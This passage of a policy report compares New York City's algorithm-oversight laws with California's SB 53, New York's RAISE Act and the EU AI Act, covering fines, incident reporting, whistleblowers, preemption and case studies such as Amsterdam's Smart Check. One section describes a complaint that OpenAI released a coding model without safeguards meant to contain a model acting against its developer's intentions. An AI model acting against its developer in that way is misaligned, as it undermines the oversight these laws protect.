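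The city missed its June 2026 deadline to open the office, though its budget included $1.4 million for six employees. In July, City & State found no sign that the office existed. City Hall said that month that work was moving ahead, but by the end of August it had announced nothing more about the office. As of early December, no public announcement showed the office at work. A mayor can't repeal the law that created the office but can still delay its opening.

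If one employee needed four weeks to assess a tool, six people would take more than a year to assess the 86 tools that agencies listed for 2025, leaving no time for new systems, complaints or unlisted tools. The office will therefore have to choose which tools to examine first, as the ADS Task Force proposed in 2019.

The office also has to decide what an assessment should measure. Darío Maestro of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project told the Council in October 2025 that the bills had a strong foundation but lacked specific standards for use and criteria for audits. Leaving those to the office makes some sense, because a test for a chatbot would be useless for a fire-risk score. But until somebody writes the criteria, an agency can't know what would count as failing. John Paul Farmer, the city's chief technology officer under de Blasio, asked whether City Hall would give the office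 a real part in decisions, and whether its reviews would be fast and flexible enough for agencies that wanted to experiment with low-risk tools.

Rashida Richardson, who edited the shadow report on the ADS Task Force, now advises the Mamdani administration on technology. Gutiérrez told City & State in July that conversations with Richardson and the new chief technology officer had encouraged her.

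### Who can fine a frontier developer

Frontier developers face larger fines and better-equipped enforcers than New York's employers do.

| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Department of Consumer and Worker Protection | $500 for a first violation, $1,500 for later ones |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York State's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | State attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
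| EU AI Act | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million and California's would be $1 million, or about 26 minutes of revenue. The RAISE Act's fines are also far below those in the version New York's legislature passed in 2025, which allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million after that.

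A small fine can still matter if customers and investors take a finding of guilt seriously. A company may also face several fines, since California's attorney general could argue that a missing framework, a false statement and an unreported incident are three violations. But unlike Local Law 144, SB 53 has no rule that counts each day as a separate violation, so a company might pay only one fine for withholding a document for months.

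SB 53 also sets these fines only for large frontier developers, so the start-up described earlier, with billions from investors and no sales, could skip its release and incident reports without risking a fine under the act.

California did not create a new agency to enforce the law. New York is putting its new AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. Financial supervisors are used to examining confidential documents from large companies, though most have not had to judge whether a test of a model's hacking ability is sound.

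In 2025 the European Commission said its AI Office had more than 125 staff. They also work on research, industrial policy and other parts of the AI Act, so fewer are available to supervise frontier models. Even so, the office is much larger than New York's planned team of six. The Commission can also require a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability in Europe or withdraw the model from the market. For a company that earns billions from European customers, losing access to them could be worse than a fine. SB 53 gives California no comparable power.

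### The complaint about OpenAI

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, on February 5, 2026, and rated its cybersecurity capability "High" under the company's own safety framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, then alleged that OpenAI had released the model without safeguards that the framework required.

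The disputed safeguards were meant to limit the damage if a model acted against its developer's intentions. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring them for any model rated High in cybersecurity. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require them only for models that also had "long-range autonomy," the ability to pursue a goal over a long period without human help. OpenAI concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but it had no definitive test for the ability and relied on other tests as substitutes.

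A large developer violates SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own framework, so the case could depend on how a court read one passage OpenAI wrote. OpenAI's explanation may be sincere, since engineers often write a policy before they have thought of every situation. But a company can benefit from its own unclear drafting, as New York's police did when their surveillance policies were too vague to audit. SB 53 has no rule that ambiguous safety frameworks be read against the developer, although courts often read ambiguous contract terms against the party that wrote them.

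OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No penalty has been publicly reported. SB 53 doesn't require the attorney general to answer a complaint or explain a decision not to sue, so outsiders can't tell whether the office rejected the Midas Project's reading of the law, thought the case too weak to win or never looked into it.

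Still, the complaint was possible only because SB 53 had made OpenAI's framework legally binding and OpenAI had published its reading of the disputed passage. The Midas Project could compare the two documents, but a New York job applicant usually has neither the employer's policy on using scores nor a record of what the employer did.

### Incident reports and whistleblowers

Enforcers depend on companies to report incidents, because comparing published documents wouldn't reveal an accident that a company kept quiet. California usually gives companies 15 days to report, and New York gives them 72 hours. These deadlines apply to different events and start at different moments, so New York's shorter deadline doesn't necessarily make its law stricter.

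The EU's code of practice sets reporting deadlines by type of harm, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The Hugging Face breach, which SB 53 apparently did not require OpenAI to report, appears to fall under the five-day deadline, if the AI Act covers a model still in testing.

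California must also give the public a way to report critical safety incidents. This could help when the harm is visible, as when a cyberattack shuts down a hospital. But the hospital's staff might not know that an AI model had carried out the attack, or whose model it was, just as job applicants may not know that software rejected them. Employees are almost the only people who could report incidents inside a company.

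SB 53 protects employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues about a violation of the act, or about a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees.

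These protections would cover a safety researcher who saw a dangerous test result, but perhaps not an engineer on another team who noticed that someone had deleted it. California's general whistleblower law might protect the engineer for reporting a suspected crime or violation, but not necessarily for reporting a danger that breaks no rule. The RAISE Act relies on New York's general whistleblower law, which covers both kinds of report and isn't limited to safety staff.

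SB 53 also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Reports through the channel may get some problems fixed sooner than a lawsuit would. But employees may not trust it if managers could easily guess who made a report, for example because only four people knew about a test.

The EU's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports through a secure website since November 2025, and the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2, 2026. Someone in San Francisco can use the website too, but would probably struggle to enforce European employment protections against an American employer.

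New York's City Council has considered paying whistleblowers as well as protecting them. Before an October 2026 hearing on AI risks, Speaker Julie Menin said that whistleblowers "deserve to be protected, rewarded and heard." *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reports that the Council had scheduled testimony from former employees Jacob Coxon (Anthropic), Alex Turner (Google DeepMind) and Daniel Kokotajlo (OpenAI). Menin also invited other current and former staff to provide information confidentially. Such witnesses are valuable partly because companies can stay away. SpaceXAI responded to a subpoena, but Menin's office did not expect it to send anyone.

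When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company and expected to lose shares that made up most of the family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take back former employees' shares. A law that only prevents retaliation at work wouldn't have addressed the threat of losing those shares.

A reward might persuade employees to report violations, but only if it were large enough. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. The maximum fine for a single violation of SB 53 is $1 million, which would not exceed that threshold, and even 30% of it would be $300,000, less than many employees at leading AI companies have in shares. A percentage reward would work much better with fines as large as those in Europe.

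The city's October bills included rewards for whistleblowers, civil fines, private lawsuits and potential criminal penalties. Testifying for the US Chamber of Commerce, Tomkowitz argued that these overlapping methods would create a substantial risk of litigation (*Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, 2026). Rewards can encourage weak accusations, and a company might have to defend itself against several parties over one mistake. But a city that relies only on its own small staff may repeat the earlier result, in which a department received two complaints in two years.

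Tomkowitz also objected that several of the bills would require companies to meet standards the city had not yet written. Maestro had made nearly the same point about the GUARD Act from the other side. A company can't comply with an undefined standard, and an enforcer can't easily prove a violation.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress could also stop states and cities from enforcing their AI laws. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The ban could have blocked enforcement of both Local Law 144 and SB 53. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove it from the bill.

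That December, President Trump instead signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened in the order to withhold some broadband funding from states that had those laws. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress would have to override the law, or a court would have to find that it conflicts with existing federal law or the Constitution.

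A developer could argue that California is regulating business nationwide, which is Congress's job. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pork that mostly affected farmers in other states. A developer could also argue that the government may not force companies to publish opinions. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled subjects like hate speech and misinformation, and a developer could compare its safety framework to those reports. California could answer that a framework is closer to a safety disclosure than to an opinion on a political controversy, because it describes how a company controls a dangerous product.

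There are good reasons to want a single national law. A developer releases the same model in every state, and fifty different deadlines for reporting an incident would create work without making the model safer. New York reduced this problem by bringing the RAISE Act close to California's law. California bars its own cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. Tomkowitz made a similar argument against New York City's bills, suggesting that the Council should ask whether it still needed them now that the state had the RAISE Act.

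The threat of a federal override can weaken enforcement even if Congress never passes one. An attorney general may hesitate to hire specialists for a law that Congress could cancel within a year, and a company under investigation has a reason to delay. So far the states have carried on, and New York is preparing to enforce the RAISE Act in January.

The effect of a federal override on oversight would depend on what replaced the state laws. A federal agency with the AI Office's powers to inspect models could do more than California can. SB 53 already lets the Office of Emergency Services allow developers to follow a federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's, if the federal rule is at least as strict. The proposed 2025 ban would have taken enforcement powers away from states and cities for ten years without giving them to any federal agency.

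## What changed after the laws passed

New York's laws on algorithms produced many documents, but it is harder to tell whether the laws changed how agencies and employers use software or how residents fare.

| Kind of change | Example | Evidence it would take |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | An agency files a report, or the city creates an office | The report or the office itself |
| Behavior | An agency or employer alters a tool, drops it or decides not to buy it | A record of the tool before and after, and a reason to think the law caused the change |
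| Results for residents | Fewer families face needless scrutiny | Outcomes before and after, compared with those of similar people whom the change didn't affect |

There has been plenty of new paperwork since the laws passed, including a list of agency tools that grew from 31 to 86 in three years, but there is almost no evidence of the laws' effects. Nobody counted how many employers used hiring software before the city began enforcing Local Law 144, so nobody can say how many stopped using it. Nobody has counted the business owners who followed bad advice from the city's chatbot either.

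Behavior is easier to study, because a few changes are on record. A disclosure law might have caused each one, but so might journalism, a lawsuit, an audit or a new mayor. Some effects of the laws may also have gone unrecorded, such as an agency's decision not to buy a tool.

### The child-protection model

The Administration for Children's Services has used its risk model since 2018, and the model was one of 16 entries in the city's first published list of tools. Few people who deal with the agency seem to have noticed. According to The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), several lawyers, advocates and parents first heard of the model from its reporters. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents in family court, said that nothing in the documents the agency hands over in such cases suggests it uses such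 a tool.

The Markup learned far more from the agency's internal technical audit, which it obtained through a public-records request. The model scored families on 279 variables, weighted using cases from 2013 and 2014. The variables included the family's neighborhood, the mother's age, the number of siblings, a caretaker's mental health and the length of calls about a child. The agency's auditors acknowledged that the training data probably contained "some implicit and systemic biases" and that geography could partly stand in for race. Past calls to the agency could also partly stand in for race, since callers report Black families at seven times the rate of white families.

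The auditors also wrote that the model's predictions about the cases it flagged were "more likely to be incorrect than correct." This is because severe harm is rare. If it followed 1% of 50,000 investigations, there would be 500 such cases. Even if the 3,000 highest-scoring cases included all 500, a team reviewing them would still see 2,500 in which no such harm followed. The agency's auditors concluded that the model still predicted harm better than the agency's earlier rules of thumb, such as picking out children under one year old.

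The agency kept the model after the article appeared in May 2025, but that year it retrained the model on cases from 2012 to 2022 and stopped collecting identifying information other than the case number. Its entry for the NYC Office of Technology and Innovation's annual report gave two reasons for the retraining. It was sending more families to a program called CARES instead of a standard investigation, and the model had never scored those cases. The agency also cited "data drift," meaning that a model trained on old cases fits new ones less well as policies change. Nothing in the public record contradicts this explanation, though the timing might suggest a response to the article. Without published error rates, outsiders can't tell whether the new version is fairer than the old one.

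Disclosure didn't discourage the agency from using more software of this kind. It listed six tools for 2025 and had started using at least three of them since 2023, though one of those three only forecasts workloads. In a critical 2026 essay, Defector reports that the agency considers public oversight unnecessary because the tools only help staff decide which cases to look at first.

The extra review's effect on families is unknown. Marisa Kaufman, an agency spokesperson, told The Markup that the agency hadn't studied how the review affects a case, including whether the child is removed from home, and that designing an experiment to find out wasn't feasible. But the agency may not need an experiment. Its team reviews the highest-ranked cases until it runs out of capacity, so families just above the cutoff should closely resemble those just below it. Comparing the two groups' outcomes would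 show the review's effect, at least for cases near the cutoff. The agency might need several years of data to measure the effect on severe harm, which is rare, but removals and referrals to services are more common.

Rittenhouse (2026) did something similar in Allegheny County, using the introduction of the county's screening tool to measure its effect on racial disparities. The study found that the tool reduced disparities in both screening decisions and home removals. Allegheny's tool helps workers decide whether to investigate a report, so this result provides little evidence about New York's model, but the study shows that a child-protection algorithm can be studied this way.

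### The chatbot anyone could test

Anyone could type a question into the MyCity chatbot, so reporters could examine it without a records request. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) recounts what reporters from The Markup and THE CITY, a local newsroom, found in 2024. They received answers saying that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, and others suggesting that landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and that shops could refuse cash, even though a 2020 city law forbids them to.

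Within days, the city changed the chatbot's page to describe it more prominently as a "beta product" and to tell users not to treat its answers as legal advice (THE CITY, 2024). Mayor Adams said he had given the story to his staff and told them to fix the problems. The city later improved some answers and apparently limited which questions the chatbot would answer. The reporting clearly caused at least the changes to the page, and no disclosure law was involved.

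But the chatbot stayed online for another 22 months. In late December 2025, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the city had spent more than $100 million on the wider MyCity project with little result. It also found that the chatbot was still giving inaccurate and inconsistent answers.

A month later Mayor Mamdani, facing a $12 billion budget gap, named the chatbot as a possible cut. His spokesperson told The Markup that a member of the transition team had seen the newsrooms' reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money. She didn't mention the Comptroller's audit or any disclosure law. The city had taken the chatbot down by February 4, 2026. It had cost about half a million dollars, or 0.004% of the gap, and Mamdani acknowledged that cutting it would not close the gap.

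The evidence against the chatbot had been public since 2024, but the city did not shut it down until it had a mayor with no reason to defend it. If Adams had won another term, the chatbot might well still be running.

### Employers that stepped back

The best evidence that a New York disclosure law changed behavior without enforcement concerns employers. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, said people had told him they stopped using AI in hiring because of Local Law 144, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back*. Paradox.ai, which sells recruiting software, said many of its clients had contacted it with concerns about the law. At the time, the city had received no complaints and penalized nobody.

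Still, these accounts come from one lawyer describing unnamed employers and one vendor describing its clients, so it's unclear whether they cover a few companies or hundreds. Vendors could probably help answer that, since their records should show which New York customers switched off scoring features in 2023 and whether customers in other cities did the same.

It's also unclear whether applicants gained when an employer dropped its software. Some of Schulman's clients feared that applicants would lose out. Private equity firms and investment banks have often recruited through alumni networks and word of mouth, and these clients had hoped software would lead them to people they wouldn't otherwise have contacted. But the journalism professor Hilke Schellmann has described a tool that marked down résumés containing the word "women's," as in "women's chess club." Those applicants would be better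 off without the tool, unless the recruiters who replaced it marked them down too.

Other employers may have kept the software and changed how they used it. Schellmann said many avoid the law by pointing to some human involvement in hiring. An employer that added a recruiter for this reason would have changed its process because of the law, but applicants would gain little if the software's score still decided who got an interview. The published audits can't show how common this is, because employers outside the law don't have to post them.

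More encouragingly, some auditors have reported that clients who came for the required audit went on to write broader AI policies, or at least gathered information about their systems in one document. But auditors sell such services, and nobody has checked whether the policies changed who gets hired.

### Smart Check in Amsterdam

Amsterdam did stop a system before putting it into full use. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes a model called Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019. The nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports investigated the case with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw, and the Pulitzer Center republished their story. Smart Check was meant to take over the first screening of welfare applications, in which a caseworker decides which ones to send to investigators. Investigators could demand bank records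 or visit an applicant's home, and they found nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigated. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while catching a larger share of the applications with errors.

The city took unusual care in designing the model. It chose a type that lets people see how each fact affects a score, and limited the model to 15 facts, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid facts that could stand in for them, such as postal codes. Its data protection officer and the consulting firm Deloitte, among others, approved the project.

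The Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, persuaded the city to drop some variables, including age, but in March 2022 it called for an end to the experiment. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and then ran it on a year of applications that caseworkers had already handled. Investigators rechecked the cases it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives error rates for the first version, rounded here:

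| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, per 100 applicants | 35 | 53 |
| Wrongly flagged, per 100 applicants | 14 | 18 |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |

These figures show why "unbiased" needs a definition. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, but a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong. If the true rate of problems differs between two groups, reducing one of these gaps tends to widen another. The city chose to equalize the number of people wrongly flagged per 100 applicants in each group, because it wanted needless investigations to affect each group equally.

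By that measure, applicants with non-Western nationalities were nearly twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with Western ones. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data, making some past cases count more than others. It gave more weight to people with Western nationalities among cases that had deserved investigation, and to people with non-Western nationalities among cases that hadn't. On the old applications, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared, though the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

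A live pilot followed in the summer of 2023, with nearly 1,600 applications and real consequences for the people the model flagged. The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now wrongly flagging Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also sent more people to investigators than before and was hardly any better at identifying those who warranted investigation.

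Lighthouse Reports suggests the city set the threshold for flagging someone too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could easily have raised the threshold, but nobody has a good explanation for the reversed bias. The published accounts disagree about whether caseworkers screened the same applications as the model during the pilot. If caseworkers didn't, the comparison between them and the model depends on figures from an earlier period.

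The project team wanted about another year to improve the model. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, told the city council that he had ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias."

The direct cause of the decision was the city's own test. The team had understood from the start that the city would cancel the project if it couldn't correct the bias. The journalists' story came out 19 months after the decision, so it can't have been a cause. The city had given Lighthouse Reports the model's code after a records request in January 2023, and had submitted Smart Check to its public algorithm register that spring, so officials knew that outsiders could examine their work. But no published account credits the request or the register with stopping the project.

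Politics made that threat credible. A few years earlier, the Dutch tax authorities' use of risk profiles had contributed to false fraud accusations against nearly 35,000 parents, and the national government resigned over the scandal in 2021. New York's child-protection agency also tested its model and found signs of bias, but the public saw the document reporting this only after a records request, and no elected official had to defend the result before the City Council.

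Even Amsterdam's decision is not clearly a success for welfare applicants. They escaped a model that was sending more of them to investigators, but went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city promised a report on human bias in the process and has postponed it several times. The city spent roughly €535,000 on Smart Check, about as much as New York's chatbot cost, and learned some useful lessons that it has not yet applied to its caseworkers.

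### When disclosure changes conduct

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil have studied why some disclosure laws change conduct and others don't, most fully in their 2007 book *Full Disclosure*. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) sets out the underlying theory. After a law makes an organization publish information, people have to notice it, understand it and act on it. The organization then has to notice their response and find it worthwhile to improve. If any step fails, the organization may publish the information without changing its conduct.

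People are most likely to use information that matters to them, makes sense at a glance and reaches them while they are choosing. *What Makes Transparency Work?* (Fung, Graham and Weil, online 2009) describes its book's model case, a Los Angeles County rule that makes restaurants post a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. Diners see the grade at the door and can eat elsewhere, so a restaurant with a C loses money and has a reason to clean its kitchen.

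Researchers disagree about how well even the restaurant grades worked. An early study by Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie found that the grades cut hospital stays for food-related illness by 20%. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, used better data and concluded that the finding didn't hold up. The state's largest salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness there would probably have fallen anyway. In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) defended their result but acknowledged that the decline was not statistically significant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. Economists still disagree about a simple letter grade after two decades, so a quick verdict on bias audits is unlikely.

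The theory still helps explain New York's results. Suppose a job applicant receives the notice that Local Law 144 requires and finds the employer's audit, which gives women an impact ratio of 0.75. The information matters to her and arrives before the decision, but she can't compare it with other employers if most of them publish nothing. The notice has to explain how to request another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. If she needs the job, she will probably apply anyway. Fung and colleagues similarly argue that labels on hazardous chemicals at work had little effect partly because workers had few other jobs to choose from.

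The employer is also unlikely to notice her reaction, whereas a lawsuit would be harder to ignore. If five of 400 applicants withdraw because of the audit, the employer still fills the job from the remaining 395, and nobody tells it why the five left.

A welfare claimant has even less choice. There is only one welfare office, so even if she learned that a model had flagged her application, she couldn't take it elsewhere. A parent under investigation by New York's child-protection agency has no alternative either, and never learns that the model flagged the case. Disclosure can help these people only through politics or the courts, and usually only if somebody else acts for them. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council took on this role and got some variables removed, though it couldn't stop the pilot. In New York, mostly reporters took it on.

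Fung and colleagues also found that organizations sometimes change before anyone reacts. American manufacturers promised large cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public first saw their figures. New York employers who dropped hiring software before the city had received a single complaint may have done the same. But Fung and colleagues call a law effective only if it advances its purpose, not whenever it has effects. Local Law 144 seems to have had effects, but showing that it was effective would require evidence that employers now discriminate less.

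Disclosure is sometimes the wrong tool. In *Targeting Transparency*, Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) advise governments to consider other approaches when there are no agreed measures, when the risk is hard to communicate, or when no agency has the capacity to run the system. All three conditions fit New York fairly well. A minimum accuracy standard for a child-protection model, or a ban on using neighborhood as an input, would protect even a parent who had never heard of the model.

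### The case for indirect benefits

Defenders of the early laws can argue that this is the wrong test for a first attempt, because even a weak law might give people a vocabulary for discussing algorithms, train some experts and make the next law better. In November 2019, Human Rights Watch's *Auditing Algorithms in New York City* called the mayor's new oversight post "an important first step," but criticized the post's exemption for police investigative tools.

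The laws seem to have helped most by giving researchers shared terms and material to study. Before Local Law 144, few people outside employment law had reason to calculate an impact ratio for software. Researchers now have 116 audits to criticize, and Gerchick and colleagues used them to draw up ten recommendations for future laws. The city's lists contain little detail, but specialists have found them useful too. A writer for the Social Science Research Council used the 2020 list to trace one of the child-protection agency's models back to 2017, when it had a different name. Families may never read such a list, but researchers and reporters can use it to work out which records to request.

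The record on expertise is mixed. Richardson went from criticizing the ADS Task Force to advising the mayor. But the city lost its algorithms officer, and the department enforcing the hiring law did not use its own audit workbook.

Later laws matter most to the argument and are the hardest to judge. The GUARD Act's new office closely resembles what the Task Force proposed in 2019, which suggests the proposal survived. But council member Gutiérrez argued for the act largely by attacking the Adams administration's AI plan, which she called "words on a page," according to Route Fifty. The Council could also draw on years of critical journalism and a state audit. It might have passed something similar without the Task Force, perhaps sooner, since members had less reason to act while a study was under way.

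Later laws also did not always fix earlier faults. Local Law 35 relied on agencies to report their own tools, as the executive order before it had. Gerchick and colleagues cite research showing that industry lobbying shaped the definition in Local Law 144, so its greater precision compared with Local Law 49 may not reflect learning.

The POST Act, which covers police surveillance, is the defenders' best example. The police inspector general's yearly reviews exposed gaps in the law, and the Council amended it to close some of them. This fits what Weil and colleagues observed, that disclosure policies tend to decay unless somebody has a reason to strengthen them. The hiring law went more than two years without a comparable official review. The State Comptroller published one in December 2025, and only five months later a council member proposed a dedicated oversight office.

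The early laws helped later ones, most clearly where an official had the job of finding and publishing the early laws' faults. But the help came slowly. Seven years after the Task Force recommended a permanent office, there is still no sign that one is operating.

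## Where cities and AI developers differ

Some of New York's problems came from conditions specific to city government, which California and the European Union may not face. Other problems are likely to be worse when a frontier developer owns the software.

### Companies that can sue or leave

Frontier AI developers are harder to oversee than city agencies in one respect. A mayor can order an agency to open its files, while California can demand from OpenAI only what the law allows, and OpenAI can afford to fight each demand in court. But New York's mayors mostly chose not to give that order. They had a reason to keep outsiders away from agencies' tools, since a faulty tool embarrasses the mayor as well as the agency. California's attorney general has less reason to protect OpenAI, although the state benefits from the industry's jobs and taxes.

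A private company can also avoid a law by changing how or where it operates. An employer that dislikes Local Law 144 can stop using its hiring software and keep recruiting, as some apparently did. A frontier developer would find it harder to avoid California's law, because moving its offices out of the state probably wouldn't exempt it while it still had customers there.

Companies have sometimes kept models out of places with stricter rules. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a paper from the British research group GovAI (not San José's coalition of a similar name), examined 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of them in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributed 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation, especially rules on personal data, and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had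 caused any. Europeans waited 71 days to use Claude 3 Opus in a web browser while it was the top-ranked model, but software developers there got it at the same time as Americans.

The four companies did not delay or withhold any public releases in the first five months of 2026. The data end two months before the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on these models, so they don't show how companies respond to enforcement. Still, a company that stayed in Europe despite the privacy rules there is unlikely to leave California because it has to publish reports.

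### Five developers and thousands of employers

In practice, SB 53's heavier duties apply to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, according to Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* (2026). Oversight is much easier with so few companies to watch. If one of the five published no safety framework, reporters would notice within days, whereas an employer with no bias audit doesn't stand out among thousands of others.

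An overseer could also study each company closely. METR's autumn review of Anthropic occupied about two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks, so one person could repeat it at all five companies in less than three years. Spending one week on each of the 391 employers whose websites students searched in New York would take one person about eight years.

Even a list of five companies can be wrong. This one leaves out Elon Musk's xAI, although *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) includes xAI's Grok-3 among the leading frontier models. A correct list of companies also wouldn't show outsiders which models exceed the law's threshold.

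Because there are so few frontier developers, an evaluator who falls out with one may lose access to a fifth of the companies worth studying, whereas a bias auditor who offends a New York employer can look for another client.

### Harm without a complainant

City software makes many decisions about particular people, so those people can complain and an agency can count the mistakes. New York's child-protection agency, for example, can check what happened to children after an investigation. But nobody can calculate an error rate for a catastrophe that has never happened. If no one has used a company's model to build a weapon, the safeguards may be good, or nobody capable may have tried. This difference probably makes frontier oversight harder than any of the others do.

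The cities' advantage was smaller in practice, because people often didn't know that software had affected them. Some harms from frontier AI now have more obvious victims. *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (Johnson, 2026) describes cyberattacks by AI agents on governments, banks and private companies. A bank that finds an intruder in its network has investigators and lawyers, so it is much better placed to complain than a rejected job applicant.

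For biological weapons, overseers still have to learn from near misses and insiders. Bommasani and colleagues recommend a reporting system for AI incidents and point to aviation, where NASA collects confidential safety reports for the Federal Aviation Administration. They acknowledge that people often don't report incidents even when the law requires it, as with bad reactions to vaccines. As for insiders, Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed the group of employees it protects.

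### Models replaced within months

New York's child-protection agency retrained its risk model in 2025, seven years after first using it. The four companies in GovAI's data each averaged about one release a month over eight years, though many were presumably variants of the same model. A yearly audit like the one in Local Law 144 would often describe a model that customers had already stopped using.

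Frequent releases make it harder to judge any single model, but they also give an overseer more chances to learn. Someone who finds a weak test in a company's March report can see by summer whether the company has improved it. Testing methods and the people responsible for them also tend to stay in place longer than any one model, which is a reason to examine the company as well as its latest product.

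The law may struggle to keep up with AI developers. Lawfare describes SB 53's yearly recommendations for updating the law as a feedback loop, but the legislature has to act on them. Moses (2026) notes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that new laws usually take effect the following January, so a bill introduced in January 2027 would usually take effect in January 2028. At the average pace in GovAI's data, each developer would have made about twelve more releases by then.

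### Governments as customers

Cities can bargain with software vendors before signing a contract, but few governments have that power over a frontier developer. If a state spent $20 million a year with a company that earns $20 billion, it would supply 0.1% of the company's revenue, and the company could sell the same computing capacity to somebody else.

California is trying to use its purchasing power anyway. In March the Governor of California (2026) told officials to recommend ways to stop state bodies from hiring companies that a court had found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. That could matter for surveillance software, but it has little to do with catastrophic risk. Weak purchasing power makes frontier oversight harder and leaves governments more dependent on legislation.

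### How much weight each city law deserves

Local Law 144 is the closer match for the frontier laws because it binds private companies and lets them decide whether it covers them. Bommasani and colleagues, writing for California's working group, cite New York's null compliance as a warning about laws whose scope only the regulated party can determine. The hiring law is most useful as evidence about self-classification, published audits and enforcement. It is weaker evidence about access to data, because an employer usually didn't build the tool it uses, whereas a frontier developer trained its own model.

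Local Law 49 only set up a committee to study the city's own agencies. Its failure is weak evidence of how a company would respond to a binding duty backed by a fine. It is more relevant to voluntary arrangements, such as the testing agreements with the UK and US institutes, and to advisory groups.

The California working group was also such a group, and it did much better. Governor Newsom requested its report in September 2024 and received it nine months later, half the time that New York's ADS Task Force had. He signed SB 53 in September 2025. But the working group's assignment was easier. It had three academic and policy leaders instead of many agency officials, and it could work from published research without needing anyone's permission to inspect a system.

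### The precedents California used

The group, formally the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, drew mainly on three histories: internet security, tobacco and fossil fuels.

The internet's first designers built it for a small community whose members trusted one another. In 1988 a graduate student released a program, the Morris worm, that reached 5% to 10% of all connected machines within a day. The underlying weaknesses remained as the network grew, and the group concluded that governments should act while early choices are still easy to change. New York's experience also suggests that early choices last, but it complicates the advice to hurry, because a weak early rule can be as hard to change as a weak early design. The city still relies on agencies to identify their own tools, as it has since 2019.

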